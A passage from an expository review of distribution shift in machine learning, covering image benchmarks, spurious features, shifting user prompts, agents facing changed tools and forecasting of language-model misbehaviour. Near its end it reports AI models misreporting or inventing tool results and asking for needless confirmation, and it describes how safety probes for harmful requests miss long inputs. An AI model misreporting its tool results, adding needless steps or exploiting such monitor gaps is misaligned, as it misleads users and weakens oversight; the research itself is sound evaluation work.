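| CIFAR-10 | Random noise, independent at each pixel | 0.44 |
| Tumour images | New hospital | No clear line |

The line usually lies well below equal accuracy, so models lose accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, its settings, the length of training or the number of training examples moved the network along the line and rarely off it. This explains why many robustness techniques looked better than they were. A technique that raises ordinary accuracy also raises accuracy under the shift, and its inventors may report the second gain as robustness.

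Miller and colleagues show how such a line could arise in a simple model. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input x is a list of d numbers. In training, x has mean yμ and independent noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ is a list of d weights whose squares sum to 1. For inputs with y = 1, θ·x has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). By symmetry, it is equally accurate on the other class.

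Now let the shift multiply the mean by a, move it by b in a random direction Δ, and multiply the noise by c. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/cσ) θ·Δ

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to 0 (typically about 0.01 when d is 10,000). This leaves only the first term, so every classifier lies on a line with slope a/c. If a/c = 0.7, classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% have accuracies of about 72%, 88% and 95% under the shift.

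The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifier has learned. If Δ points against the weights θ, the last term can be large and negative, and two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can lose very different amounts of it under the shift. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can push a model above the line. This may explain why, on the animal photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles helped. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, pretraining raised accuracy but the networks stayed on the same line.

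The tumour images are the clearest exception. Among networks with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so ordinary accuracy was almost no help in predicting how these networks would do there. Averaging each type of network over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

Even where the line fits almost perfectly, drawing it requires labelled data from the shift, because ordinary accuracy doesn't determine the slope. A developer has to test several models on the shifted data first. After that, a similar new model's ordinary accuracy predicts its shifted accuracy well, so the developer can skip most later tests.

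### A feature that helps in training and misleads in deployment

Ordinary accuracy can also be misleading. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model learned to detect the tube. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on the training data but doesn't hold elsewhere.

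As an invented example, suppose half of all images show a collapsed lung, and a model that looks only at the lung is right 85% of the time everywhere. In the training hospital, 90% of the patients with a collapsed lung have a tube and no healthy patient does. The rule "tube means collapsed" is therefore right for 90% of the patients with a collapsed lung and all the healthy ones, or 95% overall. The developer wants to use the model on new patients, who haven't been treated yet and so have no tube. The rule calls all of them healthy and is right 50% of the time.

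Let s be the share of cases in which a model follows the tube instead of the lung. Then

ordinary accuracy = 85% + 10s points

accuracy on untreated patients = 85% − 35s points

Among these models, each additional point of ordinary accuracy comes with a 3.5-point drop in accuracy on the patients for whom it matters most. The model with the best ordinary score misses every collapsed lung, and a developer who selects on that score would choose it.

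Models also differ in how well they read lungs. If they all rely on the tube equally often, those that read lungs better score higher on both tests, and the points on the plot form a rising line. So whether the line rises or falls depends partly on how the models in the collection differ.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed falling lines for this reason. They took ten networks already trained on the tumour images and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The changes in ordinary accuracy were small, so they also used a method that trains 24 versions of the last layer at once and pushes each to depend on different features.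 These versions covered a much wider range of accuracies and made the falling pattern obvious, alongside a rising one.

When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the inverse correlation disappeared. These versions had similar ordinary accuracies but very different accuracies at the new hospital, so the plot showed a vertical line. An earlier large study had seen the same vertical line and reported no trade-off. Teney and colleagues then trained standard networks on five other datasets and found some inverse correlation on four. On the waterbird photographs, and on the Wild-Time task of predicting a research field from a paper's title, the point in training with the highest ordinary accuracy was often a poor point to stop for accuracy under the shift.

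They say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Their most striking plots come from models deliberately made to differ from one another. Their point about selection still holds, because anyone who keeps only the models with the best ordinary accuracy can't discover that a slightly worse one would have done better in deployment.

When some training labels are wrong, models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy under a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the correct answer to the region. With clean labels, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy under the shift. The relationship reversed when they added a lot of label noise and trained the networks until they had memorised every label. It stayed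 positive, but was weaker, when training stopped before the networks memorised the noisy labels. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details of the image that are unrelated to the answer, and a shift can change those details. In simulations, adding training data of the same quality raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift, because it also added wrong labels.

### Whether the benchmarks contain such features

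Many benchmarks show a rising line, which is odd if misleading features can do so much harm. Some researchers conclude that the harm is rare. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that special training methods resisted label noise better than ordinary training in synthetic experiments, but weren't reliably more accurate on real benchmarks. They conjecture that spurious correlations may harm ordinary training less in practice than the theory suggests.

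Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. On a benchmark that shows the line, a model that exploits every pattern in the training data also does well on the shifted data, so the benchmark can't separate models that use the tube from models that read the lung. They found that most of the leading datasets still show the line. They recommend looking for natural events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic.

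The criticism applies to using these benchmarks to conclude that a model ignores spurious features in general and will therefore be safe at a hospital where it wasn't tested. If the shifted data come from the hospital that will use the model, it is good news that models with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy there, and the developer has no reason to reject the test.

Averages can also hide the problem within a single deployment. Suppose the new hospital's images are 80% like those in training and 20% from untreated patients. Overall accuracy is then

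0.8 × (85 + 10s) + 0.2 × (85 − 35s) = 85 + s

The model that relies entirely on the chest tube scores 86% overall, one point more than the model that uses the appearance of the lungs, but it misses every untreated patient with a collapsed lung. A plot of overall scores would show a slight rise.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden groups in real data. They trained up to 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used a search to select the subset of shifted examples on which accuracy fell most consistently as ordinary accuracy rose, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

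The largest subset with a negative correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, as a share of all the shifted images, was in chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For animal photographs from a new camera, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000. In a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly negative subset found contained only about 6% of the images.

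A search for negative correlations among thousands of examples will tend to find some, and the subset it finds need not match any group a user would recognise. Two checks make chance an unlikely explanation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the effect. But Salaudeen and colleagues had trouble saying what the images in most subsets have in common. In the X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lung was somewhat more common in the subset (68%) than overall (61%). A developer can rely more on groups chosen in advance for a medical or practical reason, such as patients not yet treated.

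### From one shifted test to another

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether a training method that copes with several known shifts will also cope with a new one. They used DomainBed, a shared set of tests covering seven image datasets, and trained on all but one of a dataset's domains, then tested on the one left out. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, tried 20 random choices of settings for each, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

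Ordinary training averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their ordinary training also beat the best published result on all four datasets for which they give a comparison. For example, it reached 85.7% against 84.5% on the mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They credit a larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes this as proof that earlier gains came mostly from inconsistent testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more careful and say some rival methods might also improve with the same treatment.

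Differences between datasets disappear in the averages. MMD, a method that makes a network's internal features look alike across domains, beat ordinary training by 2.1 points on animal photographs from new locations but did 1.8 points worse on a large dataset of pictures in different styles. Group DRO was within 0.2 points of ordinary training when the domains were four collections of photographs, but 7.5 points behind on the dataset of pictures in different styles. A developer who chose a method because it did well on one of these shifts could easily have done worse than ordinary training on another.

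The study also directly tests whether one shift helps to prepare for another. Developers have to choose settings, such as how fast a network learns, before they see the test domain. They can choose the settings that do best on held-out data from the training domains, or they can leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the missing one. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% with the first method and 63.8% with the second, even though the second imitates the shift to a new domain. Most of the difference comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, without which the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. The second method may have done worse because it left one domain fewer to train on while the settings were being compared.

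On the coloured digits, the relation between colour and the correct answer changes from domain to domain, as with the chest tube. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only the training domains, all nine methods scored about 52%. When they made limited use of labelled data from the test domain, ordinary training reached 58.5% and IRM reached 70.2%. IRM was designed to handle misleading features such as colour, but it helped here only when its settings were chosen with some information about the shift.

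*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found much the same with medical data. Specialised methods did significantly better than ordinary training only when the researchers added an extremely strong misleading feature and then reversed it in the test. In that case, ordinary training did worse than chance, and even the specialised methods fell far short of a model trained without the feature.

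Newer methods have improved the averages, but unevenly across test domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a method called GMoE averages 87.3%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. GMoE is 7.7 points ahead when the test domain is cartoons and 0.4 points behind when it is sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes testing on several domains at once, which would reduce the influence of a single favourable test.

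Similar problems affect classifiers that screen harmful requests to language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested malicious-prompt classifiers on datasets left out of training and tried seven standard remedies for the loss of accuracy. The remedies' effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, and none closed the main model's 8.4-point gap. This is probably because the signals that identify a prompt as malicious overlap with those that identify its dataset, so removing one also damages the other.

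### Language models across several shifted tests

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a language model that does well on one shifted test also does well on others. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, then tested it on the other dataset and on six more, some of which other researchers had built to catch models that use shortcuts.

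Scores varied widely from test to test, and whether OPT or OLMo2 did better depended on the test. After training on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on the other standard dataset, and the largest OLMo2 model scored 84.1%. On PAWS, which contains sentence pairs with similar wording, OPT scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while OLMo2 scored 69.6%. On SciTail, which comes from science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 scored 60.7%.

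Scores on two shifted tests can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy on the original dataset and on every shifted one at many points during training. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve that predicts its score from accuracy on the original dataset, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. This difference is much like effective robustness, but measured for successive versions of one model. Suppose the curves predict that a version will score 70% on test A and 60% on test B, and it actually scores 74% and 57%. Its differences are +4 and −3 points. If the two differences usually have opposite signs across versions, the tests have a negative partial correlation.

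They found no general trend. The same pair of tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and neither choice of training data made them consistently higher.

The study covers one task, and its models are small and old by current standards. It also measures fluctuations during training, which can be partly random, and randomness pushes correlations towards zero. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a better training method, or a much more capable model, would improve results on all the tests at once. The larger OPT models did better than the smaller ones on most of them. But the study shows that doing better on one shifted test than ordinary accuracy predicts is weak evidence about how a model will do on another.

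### Which results carry over

Teney and colleagues describe how the relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data changes with the size of the shift. The two rise together under a mild shift. Under a larger shift, more features become misleading and the relation may vanish or reverse. Every model does badly on the shifted data when the shift is extreme.

The kind of shift matters as well as its size. Miller and colleagues added two kinds of random noise of similar strength to the CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent at each pixel, but 0.93 when it varied across pixels in the same way as the pictures themselves. Accuracy was also almost perfectly predictable in fog but not at the new hospital, even though fog can change a picture more visibly than a new tissue stain does.

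It seems to matter more whether the shift changes how a feature relates to the answer. Fog makes everything harder to see, but a dog's ears are still evidence of a dog, and a network that was better at recognising dogs in clear pictures is still better in fog. When none of the patients have chest tubes, the absence of a tube stops being evidence of a healthy lung, and the networks that relied on it most lose the most performance. Models that perform equally well in training can differ greatly in how much they rely on such a feature.

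This limits what a developer can infer from each substitute. Ordinary accuracy can rank similar models for a given shift if a varied group of them has already fallen on a line when ordinary accuracy is plotted against accuracy under that shift. The ranking should be checked again if the pretraining data change. A score on altered images supports a claim about that alteration, or about a natural change known to disturb the same features, such as the small changes between video frames. A score on one natural shift supports a claim about another only if there is reason to think that the same features change in the same way. For example, good results at a hospital that uses a different stain are some evidence of how a model will perform at other hospitals with different stains, but little evidence of how it will perform at a hospital whose patients are at an earlier stage of the disease.

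The fourth premise therefore needs a small correction. Tests on other shifts are poor substitutes for a first test on the expected shift, but they can replace many of the tests that follow. A small first test is enough to catch a serious failure. With 100 labelled images of untreated patients, the margin of error is about 7 points for a model with 85% accuracy and 10 points for one with 50%, so the developer would almost certainly notice the model that relies on tubes. But 100 images are too few to distinguish a model at 85% from one at 87%. If both models belong to a group whose results have already fallen on a line, the developer can choose between them by their ordinary accuracy.

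## How the use of language models shifts after release

It is much harder to tell when an input is out-of-distribution for a language model than for a tumour classifier, which has one task and a training set that its developers can inspect. A language model has learned from a large part of the internet, so almost any prompt resembles something in its training data. The model can still do worse when its users change or start asking for different things.

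### Three distributions

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word of web pages, books and computer code. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. After release, its inputs come from a third distribution, the prompts that people send it.

A prompt can resemble the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data, or the reverse. For example, the pretraining data might include many pages about tax law, while no fine-tuning prompt asks for help with a tax return. The model may then know the rules but still give poor help, because it has not practiced asking for missing figures.

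Researchers can usually measure only the shift between fine-tuning prompts and deployment prompts. They can sample and compare these directly because both are sets of prompts, whereas pretraining data consist mostly of documents, which developers seldom publish. In this comparison, P is the distribution of fine-tuning prompts and Q is the distribution of deployment prompts.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

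Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this shift with a method they call LENS. Their data come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that researchers also use to forecast how models will behave. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and answer of each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs, and split them in three ways:

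- By time, into twelve equal blocks that they call months. A model learned from prompts up to one month and then answered prompts from a later one (64 settings).
- By user group, according to how early people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. A model learned from one of eight groups and answered prompts from another (56 settings).
- By place, using nine cities, states and regions such as Paris, California and Tokyo. A model learned from one place and answered prompts from another (72 settings).

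Each of the 192 settings compared this model with an "oracle" trained on data from the target group or place. For time, the oracle was trained on all months up to and including the target month. Both models started from the same pretrained model and learned to imitate the OpenAI models' answers, so pretraining could not explain a difference between them. Fine-tuning three pretrained models, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models. Each pair answered 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the better answer or declared a tie.

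The main measure of the shift was MAUVE, a score developed to compare machine-written text with human text. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, sorts similar prompts into clusters, and compares how often prompts from the two sets, P and Q, fall into each cluster. For a range of mixtures λP + (1 − λ)Q, it calculates how far P and Q each diverge from the mixture. It then plots the two results against each other on a scale where 1 means no divergence, and the score is the area under the curve. The score is near 1 when the two sets are alike and near 0 when they barely overlap. Random samples from all of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

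| Split | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, shows why it helps to distinguish the three distributions. Perplexity on shifted prompts was close to that on random samples, and Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already made such text familiar. The models still did worse than the oracles, so low perplexity on a prompt does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to answer it well.

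They also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format. Heavy users often reused the same template. Prompts from different places reflected local culture and varieties of English. However, at least one of the Paris prompts was in French, so some of the measured shift between places may come from imperfect language filtering.

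### What the 73% loss rate measures

Averaged over the settings, the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracles. The abstract calls this "large performance drops", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in accuracy. A comparison counts as lost whether the oracle's answer was slightly or far better. If one model's answers were always a little clearer, the other would lose every comparison even if everything it wrote was correct.

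On the time splits, 81% of comparisons had a winner, so two equally good models would each have lost about 41%. The actual loss rate of 44% is only slightly higher. The loss rate rose with the gap between training and use. In one example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%. The average of 73% therefore combines a small effect of time with a very large effect of user group and place.

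The experiment's design may partly explain why models lost far more often across user groups than across time, even though MAUVE measured slightly less shift between user groups. An oracle for month 7 was trained on months 0 to 7, so half its training prompts came from the same months as those of the model it was compared with, and only an eighth came from month 7 itself. An oracle for a user group was trained on that group alone.

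The results for user groups and places are still surprisingly lopsided. Ignoring ties, the oracle won about 98% of comparisons across user groups, although both models had the same starting point and learned from answers by the same family of models. Differences in the quality of the groups' training data can't explain this, because every pair of groups appears in both directions. If one group's data were better, the oracle would win in one direction and lose in the other, and the average would be close to even.

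GPT-4o, which judged the answers, is another possible cause. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that language models have limitations as judges, and they don't report comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones. GPT-4o was told to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it may not have done so. However, its verdicts were much more even on the time splits, which is evidence against a simple preference for one position.

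Repeated templates may matter more. An oracle's training prompts didn't include the test prompts, but they could come from the same people. If a heavy user sent hundreds of variations of one request, the oracle may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. That would be a real advantage for a company that keeps the same customers, but it is weak evidence of how well a model handles prompts from new people in general. Comparing two models trained on separate samples from one group would show how uneven the verdicts are without a shift. Seegmiller and Preum report a random baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate.

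### How far this may apply to frontier models

The study is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' prompts and then wins customers of another kind. Seegmiller and Preum expect the problem to be most common in small models with dedicated user bases. A frontier developer fine-tunes on much more varied data, so fewer of its users are new in the sense the study tests. Within one model family, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of comparisons across user groups, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter model's 88%. But each was compared with an oracle of its own size, so these figures don't show whether the larger model gave better answers.

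There is good evidence that the use of frontier models shifts too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The combined share for operating software, writing and data analysis rose from about 24% to about 41%. The total variation distance between the October and April sessions was therefore at least 17 percentage points. By the bound given earlier, even a perfect measurement of October's failure rate would not have ruled out a rate 17 points higher in April.

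The success rate, however, rose over the period. Occupation made less difference than one might expect from LENS. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 34% of sessions, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Skill at the particular task mattered more. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate skill.

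This doesn't contradict LENS, because Anthropic did not compare Claude with a version fine-tuned for lawyers or novices, which might have done better. People also chose their own tasks, and a model judged success from the transcripts. But the figures make it unlikely that a frontier model fails most of the time with a new kind of user, though the 73% could be misread that way.

### Long inputs and a safety classifier

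Shifts in use can also affect the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe such a case in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes an input. Theirs was meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe adds little computation, because the model has already done most of what is needed.

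The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An existing design, the attention probe, missed 10% of harmful requests in short inputs and 88% in long ones.

| Classifier | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
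| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New design, using short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Another new design, using single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Training on long inputs repaired the probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing how the probe combines evidence also worked, and it required no long training examples. The attention probe takes weighted averages over the whole input, using weights learned from short inputs. The new design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so its score depends less on input length.

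Fixing one problem can cause another. The version that relied on single tokens caught almost every harmful long request but raised a false alarm on 7.8% of ordinary ones, and a variant flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a 1.2% false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false. Kramár and colleagues also passed a probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doing this for about 8% of inputs gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, though the estimates were imprecise.

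An overall score would have hidden the attention probe's failure on long inputs. The researchers combined all their tests into one weighted error rate, with the most weight on false alarms in everyday traffic. The attention probe's error rate was only 3.5%, lower than the single-token design's 5.4%, even though it missed nearly nine in ten harmful long requests. Long inputs were easy to foresee because they are an advertised feature of the product, but the developers had to test them separately to find the failure.

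The long test inputs were synthetic, and the ordinary ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The figures therefore describe an extreme case, and the failure rate could be much lower on inputs of more usual length. The repair also did not carry over to every other shift, as the new design still missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns of conversation. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

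### New tools and redesigned websites

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running code or booking a ticket, and uses the results to decide what to do next. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shifts in what users ask, in the tools available, in what the tools return, and in the whole subject area at once. A small shift early in a task can spoil the rest of the task because an agent's mistake becomes part of the history on which it bases every later step, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture.

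Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on simple tasks, such as looking up places, until it almost always succeeded. They then changed the tools. In one test, they changed a familiar tool's description to tell the model not to use it, and accuracy fell by 50 points. When a tool's reply directed the model to a replacement, accuracy fell by 45 points, and when two tools had to run in the opposite order, it fell by 28. The model also gave an answer in 99.8% of cases where a necessary tool had failed and no answer was possible.

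Adding disrupted examples to the training data reduced the three losses to between 4 and 10 points, and the model then declined 99.6% of the impossible tasks. The disruptions in training differed from those in the test, so the model had learned something more general about reading descriptions and replies. However, the tasks were artificial and the model was small.

The tools that AI agents use change quickly. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software, in which each "server" offers a set of tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, followed the published versions of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared. In a separate sample of remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

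In one test, a language model made realistic updates to 123 tool servers, and agents attempted the same 201 tasks before and after. Another model scored the results on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Models that scored almost the same with the original tools therefore differed a lot in how well they handled the updates. In one task, an agent had found every train from Beijing to Shanghai with a single request. After a tool's description was updated to suggest looking up station codes first, the agent searched only one pair of stations and missed the other trains.

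Some of the decline may come from harder tasks rather than from difficulty with change. Adding tools caused the largest decline, and a longer list of tools is harder to choose from even for an agent that has never seen the shorter one. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 50 real older versions of servers, where it scored 12.3% lower than on the current ones. This confirms that the version matters, but the test used older versions rather than newer ones, and the older tools may have been less useful.

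Websites change as well. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs, most of them from different eras of the web. The content and tasks stayed the same, so any difference in an agent's success came from the design. Agents that worked from screenshots were sensitive to the changes, and agents that read the page's text became brittle after fine-tuning on a single design. Training on several designs, and on a teacher model's plans and notes as well as its actions, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%.

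### Longer tasks

People may also give an agent longer tasks than its developers tested. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can read at once, since either can grow without the other. The repaired Gemini probe's success on long inputs is therefore not evidence about an agent's hundredth action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how such a shift can escape notice. A turn is the time Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. A random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about one turn that long, so a developer has to look for them deliberately.

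Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, but a hundred steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Even 37% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. The later steps may have been harder, but either way a short test would overestimate success on a long task.

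In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The best three still solved at least 79.8% of the very long tasks, and length had little effect on success at extracting structured information. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports a much steeper decline in one domain, where GPT-5-mini fell from 93% to 7% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 96% to 4% as tasks grew longer. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones manage much longer tasks, so the figures are a better guide to how success declines with length than to the length at which a current agent fails.

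### Changes in the world outside the model

An agent's surroundings can change while its model, instructions and tools stay the same. Files move, prices change, and other agents may act on the same accounts and influence one another. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools consistently gave different outputs from those at the start, although every server still had the same version number. Keeping a tool's version fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep getting the same outputs. Some changes in output are harmless, as when a tool reports new data, but the study didn't separate these from harmful ones.

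The same request can have different effects on different versions of a tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a tool that creates GitHub repositories, which are folders for code. If the request gives only a name, version 1.4 of the server makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that writes its request for version 1.4 can therefore publish private code if the request reaches a server still running version 1.3. This resembles concept shift because a request that was right for one version is wrong for the other.

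Both versions created a private repository when a request explicitly asked for one. The tool's description had changed between versions, so a careful check could have caught the difference. The same study found a Git tool whose behaviour changed while its relevant description stayed the same. A developer can detect that kind of change only by running the tool and checking what it does, not by comparing descriptions.

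## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

Developers can't list in advance every new request a language model will get, but they can look at what people asked their last model a few weeks ago. Williams and colleagues do this in a forecasting method called deployment simulation. They use an unreleased model to replay real past conversations and count how often it misbehaves. The method treats recent conversations as a sample of Q, so nobody has to describe the expected shifts. The forecast's accuracy is limited by how closely those conversations resemble the ones that follow the release.

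### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps. Call the model now in use Y and the unreleased one X.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. The researchers call what remains a prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
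3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each. A grader is a language model with instructions for recognising one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare.

For a given misbehaviour, let r(X→Y) be the share of replies that the grader flags when X answers prefixes from conversations with Y. Let r(X) be the share it flags when X is in real use. The first is a forecast of the second, and its error is

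error = max { r(X→Y) / r(X), r(X) / r(X→Y) }

If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. Williams and colleagues chose to measure error this way because they care most about forecasts that are wrong by a large factor, even when the behaviour is rare. To avoid dividing by zero, they count K flagged replies out of N as a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1), so no flags in 200,000 replies counts as 0.25 per 100,000.

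X writes only one reply per conversation. A real user would have reacted to X's earlier replies, but in early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of a reply, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine are misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

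### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, the rate of one kind changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the older test in 7 (54%).

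Three of the older test's six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test predicted no change. Without extremist content, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test 7 out of 10, a much smaller advantage. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, simulation got the direction of such changes right 84% of the time.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

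| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
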